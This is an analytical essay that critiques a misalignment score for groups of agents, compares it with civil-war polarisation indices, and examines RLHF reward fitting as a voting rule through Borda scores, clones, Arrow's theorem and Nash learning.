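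Two people can be on the same side in one area and opposed in another, even when no software is involved. Kierans and colleagues call this the "strange bedfellows" effect. The 2024 draft describes an American and an Italian on an online forum. The American wants looser gun laws and the Italian wants stricter ones, but both want tighter immigration controls and full participation in the forum. If their goals on guns are mutually exclusive and all the weights are 1, their misalignment is 1 on guns, 0 on immigration and 0 on the forum, for an average of 0.33.

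The forum's moderator is a language model that has learned mostly from American material, so it is more likely to treat the Italian's view of guns as extreme and block the post, although it would be moderate in Italy. That creates a conflict between the Italian and the moderator over the forum. The two users also conflict over guns, but according to the draft, a good moderator would let them argue. Without separate problem areas, a developer trying to reduce total misalignment might try to stop the argument instead of correcting the moderator.

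### Five simulations

Kierans and colleagues then calculated scores for larger artificial populations. Their program creates problem areas, puts several goals in each, sets the conflict between each pair of goals, and gives each agent a goal and a weight, either at random or as the experimenter chooses. They left out agents without goals to make the effects clearer. The results all follow from the formula, so they show only how the score behaves.

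| What varies | Agents | Areas | Goals per area | Weights | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of areas | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of goals | 1 to 100 | 4 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One group's weight | 1,000 | 1 to 4 | 2 or 4 | 0 to 1 for one group, 1 for the rest | 1 |
| Share with one goal | 1,000 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of conflict | 120 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 10 | Random, 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 1 |

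In the fourth simulation, the program divided the agents by a fixed rule. In the others, each point is an average of 100 runs with random goals. For the simulation of one group's weight, the text gives 1,000 agents and the chart's caption gives 100, but either number would produce nearly the same curve.

**The number of areas** did not affect the value the score settled at. With three goals per area, that value was about 0.67 whether there was one area or five, because averaging equal scores across areas leaves the result unchanged. Scores varied widely in small populations and became steadier as more agents joined.

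Kierans and colleagues take this steadiness as a sign that misalignment becomes more predictable in large populations. The expected score is two-thirds for any population of two or more, since two agents who each pick one of three goals at random will differ two times in three. As the population grows, only the scatter around that score shrinks. The result also depends on agents choosing their goals independently, and members of a political party, for example, don't.

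Misalignment rose with the number of goals per area. The score approached 0.5 with two goals, 0.67 with three, 0.75 with four and 0.8 with five, as the formula for the ceiling predicts. Each extra goal adds less, so going from two goals to three raises the score much more than going from nine to ten.

Reducing one group's weight lowered the misalignment score, but Kierans and colleagues overstate the effect. They write that giving one goal group a weight of zero effectively eliminates misalignment in that area. This is true with two goals, where the only possible conflict is between a group that cares and a group that doesn't, but not always with more.

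With four equal groups, there are six pairs of groups. Two randomly chosen agents have a one-eighth chance (2 × ¼ × ¼) of coming from any particular pair, so the six pairs add up to 0.75. Setting one group's weight to zero removes its three pairs and leaves a score of 0.375, so half the misalignment remains, among the three groups that still care. Kierans and colleagues themselves observe that the curves for four goals start higher than those for two, which fits this calculation and contradicts the general statement.

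When a group partly loses interest in an area, the score falls less than proportionally because it depends on the square root of the group's weight. With two equal groups in one area, the score is 0.5 × √w, where w is the weight of the group losing interest, so cutting w from 1 to 0.25 only halves the score. Other areas dilute the change further. If there are four areas with two goals each, one group's complete loss of interest in one area lowers the overall score by only a quarter.

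**The share of agents with one goal** also affected the score, which was highest when all the goals were equally common. The program gave a proportion *p* of the agents the first goal and divided the rest equally among the others. For a large population, the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²/(k − 1)

which peaks when *p* is 1/*k* and falls to zero when everyone shares the first goal. When nobody holds the first goal, the score equals the peak for a population with one goal fewer, because the agents are now evenly divided among the goals that remain.

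Under the formula, the number of minority goals also has almost no effect on the score when a large majority shares one goal. If 80 per cent of agents want the same thing, the score is 0.32 when the other 20 per cent agree among themselves and 0.35 when they split evenly among four goals. The difference is small because most pairs consist of two members of the majority, and most conflicts are between a member of the majority and somebody else.

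**The level of conflict** affected the score only through its average. Kierans and colleagues ran nine settings, each of which gave all the goals in an area the same conflict value. Three areas with conflict levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 scored about the same as a single area at 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a couple that fights bitterly about money but agrees completely about their children gets the same score as one that disagrees moderately about both, provided they all care equally.

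The random weights lowered these scores. If weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the geometric mean of two of them is about 0.49 on average. Ten mutually exclusive goals would score about 0.9 if every weight were 1, but only about 0.44 with these random weights.

### The car and the pedestrian

The second case study comes from CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving software. In the scenario, something unexpected appears in the road and the car must brake or swerve. Kierans and colleagues assume the obstacle is a pedestrian and compare the car's goals with the pedestrian's.

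Kierans and colleagues take the car's weights from the CARLA simulator's scoring rules and estimate the pedestrian's weights themselves. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a car's score is multiplied, for example, by 0.50 each time it hits a pedestrian, 0.60 each time it hits another vehicle, and 0.70 each time it runs a red light. Each weight is 1 minus the multiplier, which is the share of the score that the car loses.

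| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
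| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Both parties want to avoid all eight events, so their goals don't conflict, and by the model's own definitions the misalignment score should be zero. The 2024 draft dropped the conflict term and averaged the weights, which produced scores of 0.70 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.254 overall. Those figures measured how much the two parties cared about the events. The published version instead assumes that the car and the pedestrian may disagree about *how* to avoid an accident, and tries conflict values of 0.5 and 1. Neither value is based on observations of drivers or pedestrians.

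Kierans and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, each a car or a pedestrian, and varied the proportion of cars. The misalignment score was highest when the population was split evenly, as it is for any two opposing goals. Even with an even split, the score stayed low when the two groups' goals were in full conflict.

The peaks are low because the weights in the table are low. The eight geometric means average 0.21. In an evenly mixed population, about half of all pairs combine a car with a pedestrian, and the other pairs have no conflict. The peak is therefore about 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.11, at full conflict, and about 0.05 when the conflict value is 0.5. When Kierans and colleagues repeated the simulation with every weight at its maximum, the peaks rose to about 0.5 and 0.25, which confirms that the low weights were responsible.

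Hitting a pedestrian is the only one of the eight areas with a high weight on both sides. At full conflict in an evenly mixed population, it scores about 0.35, more than three times the overall figure. The other seven areas pull the average down because running a stop sign counts as much as hitting a pedestrian. Splitting traffic offences into more areas would lower the overall score further, even if nothing on the road changed.

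The car's weights also depend on how CARLA writes its rules. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the multipliers with a new formula, in which hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0 and hitting a vehicle 0.70. Under this formula, a car still loses half its score the first time it hits a pedestrian, and loses 41 per cent instead of 40 the first time it hits a vehicle. Calculating weights from those losses would give nearly the same result as Kierans and colleagues got, but using the new coefficients directly as weights would give a peak of 0.14 instead of 0.11, even though the car's incentives are practically the same.

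The 2024 draft warns against simply minimising the score between these two parties. A developer could reduce it by making the car give less weight to collisions with other vehicles, which would endanger passengers and other drivers. The draft proposes considering many stakeholders in many scenarios. Under the published formula, however, adding them to the population would not remove this incentive, because a car that gives such collisions zero weight has no conflict with anyone about them.

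## Does a misalignment score predict conflict?

A misalignment score could describe how opposed a group's goals are, predict which groups will quarrel, or help explain why they do. The score of 0.4 for noise in a block of flats describes how opposed the households' goals are. It would also predict conflict if blocks with higher scores later had more complaints. It would help explain the complaints if changing the households' goals changed how often they complained.

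Kierans and colleagues write that their simulations "validate key properties" of the model, but the results all follow from the formula. Neither the simulations nor the two case studies compare the score with an observed outcome, such as a count of complaints or crashes.

### Contention in polls and in an audit

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues applied the contention model, the score's predecessor, to a Pew Research Center survey of about 2,000 American adults and 3,700 members of a large scientific association. Contention over fracking was similar in the two groups, but contention over evolution and animal research was much higher among the public. For example, 98 per cent of the scientists said that humans had evolved, while 31 per cent of the public said that humans had always existed in their present form.

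They also used data from iSideWith, a website that matches voters with candidates. Contention was only 0.26 on whether the federal government should keep protecting national parks, but above 0.99 on whether to declare war on ISIS. Such results match most people's idea of what is controversial, which is a reasonable way to check a descriptive measure. But contention summarizes the poll answers, so those answers could hardly have shown it to be wrong.

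Tweets provided a slightly harder test. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues identified people's stances from hashtags and counted all other tweets as having no stance. Contention over the 2016 US election had small peaks on the days of the presidential debates and a much larger one on election day. This suggests that the measure can detect arguments as they happen, but doesn't show that it can forecast them.

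Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, used contention to audit Delphi, a language model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. Rystrøm turned iSideWith's questions on social issues into statements, reworded each one several times, and recorded the probabilities Delphi gave to "yes", "no" and "neutral". If Delphi reflected public disagreement, its answers should have been less certain on contentious questions. Rystrøm found no such relationship (p = 0.37), and Delphi was nearly certain about most questions. The audit is a sensible use of a descriptive measure, although iSideWith's users probably don't represent the whole country.

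### The same formula in economics

Economists and political scientists have used records of civil war to test a formula very similar to the one in the misalignment paper, which contains no comparable test itself. A few lines of algebra show how the two formulas are related.

Take a single problem area and give every agent a weight of 1. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the *n* agents who hold each goal. Counting each pair of agents in both orders, there are n(n − 1) pairs, and n²pᵢpⱼ of them combine goal i with a different goal j. The misalignment score is therefore

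M = [n/(n − 1)] × Σ pᵢpⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the conflict between the two goals and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of goals. The sum is known in ecology as *Rao's quadratic entropy*, the average difference between two organisms picked at random from a habitat. The factor in front is almost 1 in a large population.

If different goals always exclude each other, every c(i, j) is 1 and the sum becomes 1 − Σ pᵢ². Economists call this *fractionalisation*, the chance that two randomly chosen residents of a country belong to different ethnic or religious groups. In *Social divisions and Conflict*, Esteban and Mayoral derive it from an index that Greenberg proposed in 1956 to measure the diversity of languages in a country. Greenberg's index has the same form as the graded misalignment score, with the distance between two languages in place of the conflict between two goals.

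### Ten small groups or two large ones

Fractionalisation rises whenever a group splits, so it is highest when everybody belongs to a different group. The political scientist Donald Horowitz argued that violence follows another pattern, and is most common where a large minority faces a majority. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, therefore used a *polarisation* index that Reynal-Querol had proposed earlier:

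RQ = 4 Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)

If we draw three people instead of two, the term pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ) is the chance that the first two belong to group i and the third does not. The index therefore depends on how many allies people have as well as how many opponents. Multiplying by 4 makes the maximum 1. For *k* groups of equal size, fractionalisation is 1 − 1/k and polarisation is 4(k − 1)/k².

| Equal groups | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
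|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

If ten factions merged into two hostile camps, the misalignment score would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while polarisation rose from 0.36 to 1, so the two indices would imply opposite changes in the risk of conflict.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol compared them using 846 five-year observations from 138 countries between 1960 and 1999. They estimated how the probability of civil war varied with each index, controlling for income, population, exports, terrain and democracy. A coefficient is statistically significant at the usual level if its z-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is above about 1.96.

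| Ethnic index | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Fractionalisation | 1.19 (z = 1.89) | 0.17 (z = 0.19) |
| Polarisation | 2.37 (z = 2.97) | 2.28 (z = 2.23) |

Once the model included polarisation, fractionalisation added almost nothing. Raising polarisation by one standard deviation from its average increased the estimated probability of civil war by 67 per cent. Guatemala, which had a long civil war, is 55 per cent Ladino and 42 per cent Maya. Its polarisation is 0.96, close to the maximum, but its fractionalisation is only 0.52.

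The result depends partly on how studies measure war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol studied *incidence*, whether a war was going on at any point in the five years. Schneider and Wiesehomeier, in a comment also titled *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, studied *onset*, whether a new war started, and found that the effect of ethnic polarisation was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they used a larger set of countries and included smaller conflicts.

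They also showed that measured polarisation depends heavily on how groups are defined. After changes such as separating Protestants from Catholics, the United Kingdom's polarisation rose from 0.14 to 0.55, while Peru's fell from 0.88 to 0.36. Anyone who calculates a misalignment score has to make similar decisions about which goals count as the same. Measuring conflict by degree makes the score less sensitive to these decisions, because splitting one goal into two that hardly conflict barely changes it.

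### When each index should matter

Esteban and Mayoral argue that researchers should derive an index from a model of how conflict arises instead of taking one off the shelf. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested a model of this kind, in which groups spend effort to win a prize. A *private* prize, such as oil revenue, has to be shared out among the winners. A *public* prize, such as political power or religious dominance, is worth as much to each winner however many there are. In a large population, the model implies roughly that

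intensity of conflict ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

where F is fractionalisation, P is a version of polarisation that allows for the distance between groups, λ is the public share of the prize, and α is cohesion, or how much people care about the other members of their group. A larger group has more people to fight for it, but if the prize is private, each of them also gets less. Group size therefore matters more when the prize is public, and polarisation is the index that gives it more weight.

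Esteban and colleagues tested the model on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, using the distance between languages to measure the distance between groups. They counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarisation raised the estimated probability of conflict from 13 to 29 per cent, and the same move in fractionalisation raised it from 12 to 25 per cent. They used oil reserves as a proxy for private prizes and undemocratic government as a proxy for public ones. As the model implies, the effect of polarisation grew with the public share of the prize, and the effect of fractionalisation grew with the private share.

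So fractionalisation does better here than in the earlier study, at least for incidence. For the onset of conflict, polarisation was significant in all six versions of the analysis, but fractionalisation was significant in only one, even at the lenient 10 per cent level.

Esteban and colleagues also included Greenberg's index, divided by population. Its coefficient was negative, which they attribute to high cohesion within the groups that fight. The coefficient measures only the association with conflict that remains after accounting for the other two indices, so it doesn't show that misalignment prevents war. It also doesn't show that the graded score would predict conflict.

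Even a statistically significant index may be of little use for forecasting. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) complain in *The perils of policy by p-value* that studies of civil conflict had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on where conflict would start. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, searched combinations of 34 variables for 175 countries. The best predictor of conflict was past conflict, and indices of religious fractionalisation and polarisation added little.

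The evidence from civil wars doesn't refute the misalignment score. Civil wars involve organised groups with leaders and weapons, which customers who dislike impulse buying don't have, and a high score might still predict complaints or returned goods. But the evidence does make it unsafe to assume that more disagreement between random pairs means more conflict. If the model of Esteban and colleagues applies outside civil war, the score should work best where cohesive groups compete for something divisible, as when several companies' AI agents bid for the same computing time.

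### What the formula leaves out

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only parking space outside their building. The model assigns zero conflict to identical goals, so it scores Ana and Ben as perfectly aligned. If we instead describe their goals as "Ana gets the space" and "Ben gets the space", the score rises to 1. The model has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. A score of 1 also doesn't indicate whether they will take turns or damage each other's cars, because the model doesn't include strategies, threats or agreements.

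The misalignment score also leaves out power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge in their list of assumptions. If 1,000 people agree about everything and one AI system opposes them all, only 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs include the system. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.002, even if the system controls everyone's bank account.

Kierans and colleagues say one could make some agents more likely to be drawn, but they advise against it because the model's practical value lies in aligning AI more fairly. Fairness is a good reason to count people equally, but that doesn't make it a good reason to count a system that everyone depends on as one member among a thousand. A developer could avoid the problem by averaging only over pairs that include the system, which would give a score of 1 with full weights.

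They also note that the model describes a single moment and ignores goals that help each other. To track changes over time, they suggest measuring misalignment repeatedly. That would show whether the score rises before a dispute, but not why anyone's goals had changed.

The model also limits each agent to at most one goal per problem area. Someone deciding whether to eat a cookie may want both to cut down on sugar and to enjoy the cookie. Kierans and colleagues propose splitting the area into "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie". They suspect that any such inner conflict can be split this way, but do not test the idea.

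Splitting an area also changes the overall score. In the shopping example, dividing household goods into decorations and kitchenware, each still at 0.42, would raise it from 0.26 to 0.31. Adding a third area in which nobody disagrees, such as garden tools, would lower it to 0.17. The late-night recommendations would be just as bad in either case. A company that had to meet a target for the overall score could do so by adding areas without disagreement.

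The model also assumes that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody, which seems wrong if another agent is trying to persuade it. Kierans and colleagues suggest allowing a positive conflict value in such cases, or adding goals such as "Mind my own business". The first change is not enough on its own, because their simulations give an agent without a goal zero weight, which cancels any conflict. The second works if the agent gives the new goal some weight.

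### A test the score could fail

Kierans and colleagues propose applying their model to existing simulations such as Melting Pot, a collection of games for several AI agents, and Concordia, in which language models play interacting characters. A test of whether the score predicts conflict would need an outcome that the formula does not determine.

For example, researchers could form groups of 20 agents, either people or language models, and give each group an hour to agree on how to use a shared budget. Beforehand, each agent would privately state a goal and a weight, and independent raters would estimate how far the goals conflict. The researchers would set the problem areas and publish their predictions before the talks began. They would then count failed negotiations, broken promises and money lost through delay.

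Some groups would contain two camps of ten, some four camps of five, and some ten camps of two. With mutually exclusive goals and full weights, their misalignment scores would be 0.53, 0.79 and 0.95. If the score predicts conflict, the groups with ten camps should have the most conflict, whereas polarisation implies that the groups with two camps should have the most. Half the groups could divide money and the other half choose one rule for everybody, to test whether the kind of prize matters as it does in the model of Esteban and colleagues. In other groups, all 20 agents would want as much as possible from the same limited stock. Their misalignment score would be zero, so any fighting among them would be conflict that the score failed to predict.

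The researchers should estimate the relationship in half the groups and use it to forecast results in the rest. Ward et al. (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, favour forecasting partly because it helps to prevent over-fitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data. The researchers should also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as how often the same agents quarrelled in a practice round, since past conflict strongly predicts civil war. If adding the misalignment score did not improve on that baseline, using the score for prediction would be hard to justify.

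To test an explanation, the researchers would have to change the agents' goals. They could pay randomly chosen agents to pursue a different goal and see whether conflict rose or fell with the score. They could run hundreds of groups cheaply with language models, but they would have to repeat the experiment with people before applying the results to them.

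## What happens when conflicting preferences are combined into one reward?

A developer who trains a language model has to decide what the model should do, even when people disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the developer does this by fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons of answers. A single score per answer cannot match the preferences of all raters when they disagree, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule, even if nobody intended it to.

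### A reward model as an election

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the same question. A is direct, B is cautious, and C is a clumsier rewording of B. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. Sixty raters prefer A to each of the other answers, and all 100 prefer B to C.

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that a rater prefers y to z with probability

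σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons.

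If there are unlimited comparisons and each answer's reward can take any value, this procedure ranks answers by their *Borda scores*. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward an equivalent points system for elections in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof:

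1. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. With unlimited data, the loss is the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn pairs.
2. A small increase in r(y) changes the loss in proportion to the average, over the alternatives z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). This is the answer's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate.
3. At the minimum, a small change in any reward makes no difference to the loss. Each answer's predicted win rate must therefore equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
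4. All answers face the same random alternatives, and σ(t − r(z)) rises with t. An answer with a higher reward therefore has a higher predicted win rate, and so a higher Borda score.

In the example, A's score is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and C's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. B wins, although most raters prefer A. If A's reward is 0, the best-fitting rewards for B and C are about 0.31 and −1.24, which imply the following predictions:

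| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, but each option's average win rate is correct. For example, A's predicted win rates of 42 and 78 per cent average 60 per cent, as its real ones do.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO also favours answers in the order of their Borda scores.

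B may deserve to win. Every rater ranks it first or second, while forty rank A last, and many people would call B the better compromise. But Borda scores can also favour answers that nobody much likes. Shirali and colleagues analysed a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each reply. The third reply on the scale had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third, and the fourth had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each reply served as the alternative was enough to change the Borda winner.

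The winner can also depend on how the developer prepares the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now ranks first with the same raters.

### How a paraphrase can change the winner

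If the developer deletes C, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Including C had raised B's score because everyone preferred B to C.

Voting theorists call candidates *clones* if every voter ranks them next to one another, as every rater here does with B and C. Clones can affect the result even when raters can't tell them apart. Suppose we put C back and add three rewordings of A, and raters choose among the four versions of A at random. Each version of A now scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6)/5 = 0.54, and B scores (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52. A wins again because each new version adds a comparison that B loses 60 to 40.

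This is a practical problem for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. The number of versions in the data depends on how the developer sampled the answers and is weak evidence of what people want.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls a reward-fitting method robust to clones if, when a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two receive almost the same reward and the rewards of all the old answers barely change. Standard reward fitting fails this test. The paper proposes weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of A would then share roughly the weight that A had alone, and B would stay ahead.

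However, someone still has to define "near". A polite letter and a threatening one may share most of their words, and a measure that treated them as near-duplicates would hide the most important disagreement.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any set of individual rankings and always returns a consistent collective ranking.
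- If everybody prefers y to z, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of y and z depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Borda's rule violates independence, since deleting C reversed the order of A and B. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence but can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

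No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which two-thirds majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the arithmetic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires the preferred answer's reward to be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The reward would have to fall by that amount at each of the three steps around the cycle, so A's reward would have to be 2.08 lower than itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and therefore predicts an even split on every pair, despite the two-thirds majorities.

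Describing each answer in more detail can make this worse. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the descriptions become more detailed. The second comes from cycles, and it tends to grow with detail because more distinct answers can form more cycles. In their tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

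Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and correctly concludes that any voting rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship must give all decision-making authority to a single rater. RLHF violates one of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the theorem does not imply that RLHF has a dictator.

The theorem also has a limited scope. It covers only rules that use rankings alone, so a rule that also uses how strongly people feel can avoid its conclusion, provided that strength of feeling can be compared between people. It assumes that any combination of rankings might occur, which isn't true when preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, if answers run from short to long and everyone prefers answers closer to their ideal length, majority voting produces no cycles. The theorem also requires the rule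 to output a ranking. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), a rule that may choose at random can satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

The theorem implies that a developer who collects only rankings must give up at least one of its conditions, not that aligning an AI system with many people is impossible. Giving up independence is arguably worse in AI training than in an election. A ballot lists all the candidates, but a reward model learns from a small sample of the possible answers, and a different sample might have produced a different winner.

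### When the reward overrules everybody

So far each answer has had its own reward. A real reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and training chooses only the weights. They examined two main axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy:

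- **Unanimity**, which they call Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers y to z, then y gets a higher reward than z.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, then the rewards follow it.

Borda's rule always satisfies unanimity but can violate majority consistency, as it does when it puts B above A. Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are weighted sums, Bradley-Terry training can violate both axioms. Training with a wide range of other loss functions can also violate both.

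*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the surprising failure of unanimity with an example that needs only one rater. For illustration, suppose that answers X, Y and Z have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The rater gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1, so X is worth 0.1, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 0.009, which means the rater prefers Z to Y.

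Now suppose training can use any weights whose squares add up to 1. X differs from the other two answers almost entirely in the first feature. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, where Z is slightly lower than Y, so Y gets a higher reward than Z. With several raters, an explicit limit on the weights is unnecessary because their disagreements penalise large differences in reward, which has much the same effect.

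Ge and colleagues designed one of several attempted repairs, a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the remaining answers from the highest Copeland score down and takes the first one that a weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that a weighted sum can represent each rater's own ranking.

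Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. But under suitable assumptions, a reward trained as a weighted sum of features satisfies unanimity if the compared answers differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and always by the same amount. It may still violate majority consistency. Real datasets are not this regular, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

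Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each answer's reward deviate from the weighted sum and find the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it. The deviations are defined only for answers in the dataset, so a developer could score new answers only with the weighted sum. Their second method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On one set of real preferences, this method produced 16 per cent fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so most of the violations remained.

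These theorems show that failures can happen but don't show that they are common. The linear model also doesn't cover reward models that learn their features during training, as many do. A large group of raters will also seldom be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods that train a model on a constitution. In that case, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could receive the higher reward.

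### A policy that no rival beats

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses the pairwise preferences P(y, z) instead of giving each answer a score. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy.

When the set of answers is finite, there is always a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every rival. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy produces an answer, and a random rater picks the better one. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. An equilibrium policy therefore has this property. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies it with a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that may choose its winner at random. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a model against versions of itself.

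For the 100 raters, Nash learning always chooses A, which beats each rival 60 to 40. For the Condorcet cycle, it chooses each answer a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a method based on maximal lotteries to train a language model on a simulated population with cyclic preferences over three colours. The trained model named each colour about 33 per cent of the time.

Exact copies of an answer make no difference to a maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can. The guarantee that no rival beats it on average may also do little for a minority, since the forty raters who rank A last would get A every time.

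### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion* measures how far a method can fall short of giving people what they value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it using the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. Distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means it could achieve as little as a third of that.

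In this model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 5, someone who values y at 1 and z at 0 chooses y more than 99 per cent of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons contain little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose β is 5 and 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly even. The special answer has a higher average utility (0.2 against 0.08), but if each person makes only one comparison, no method can find it except by luck.

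Gölz and colleagues proved that in the worst case every method must have a distortion of at least

K = (β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

when there are many possible answers and one comparison per person. K is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. They compared this with what existing methods achieve, both with and without a limit on how far the trained model may drift from the model it started as:

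| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | From about β, for large β, up to K² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | K | K |

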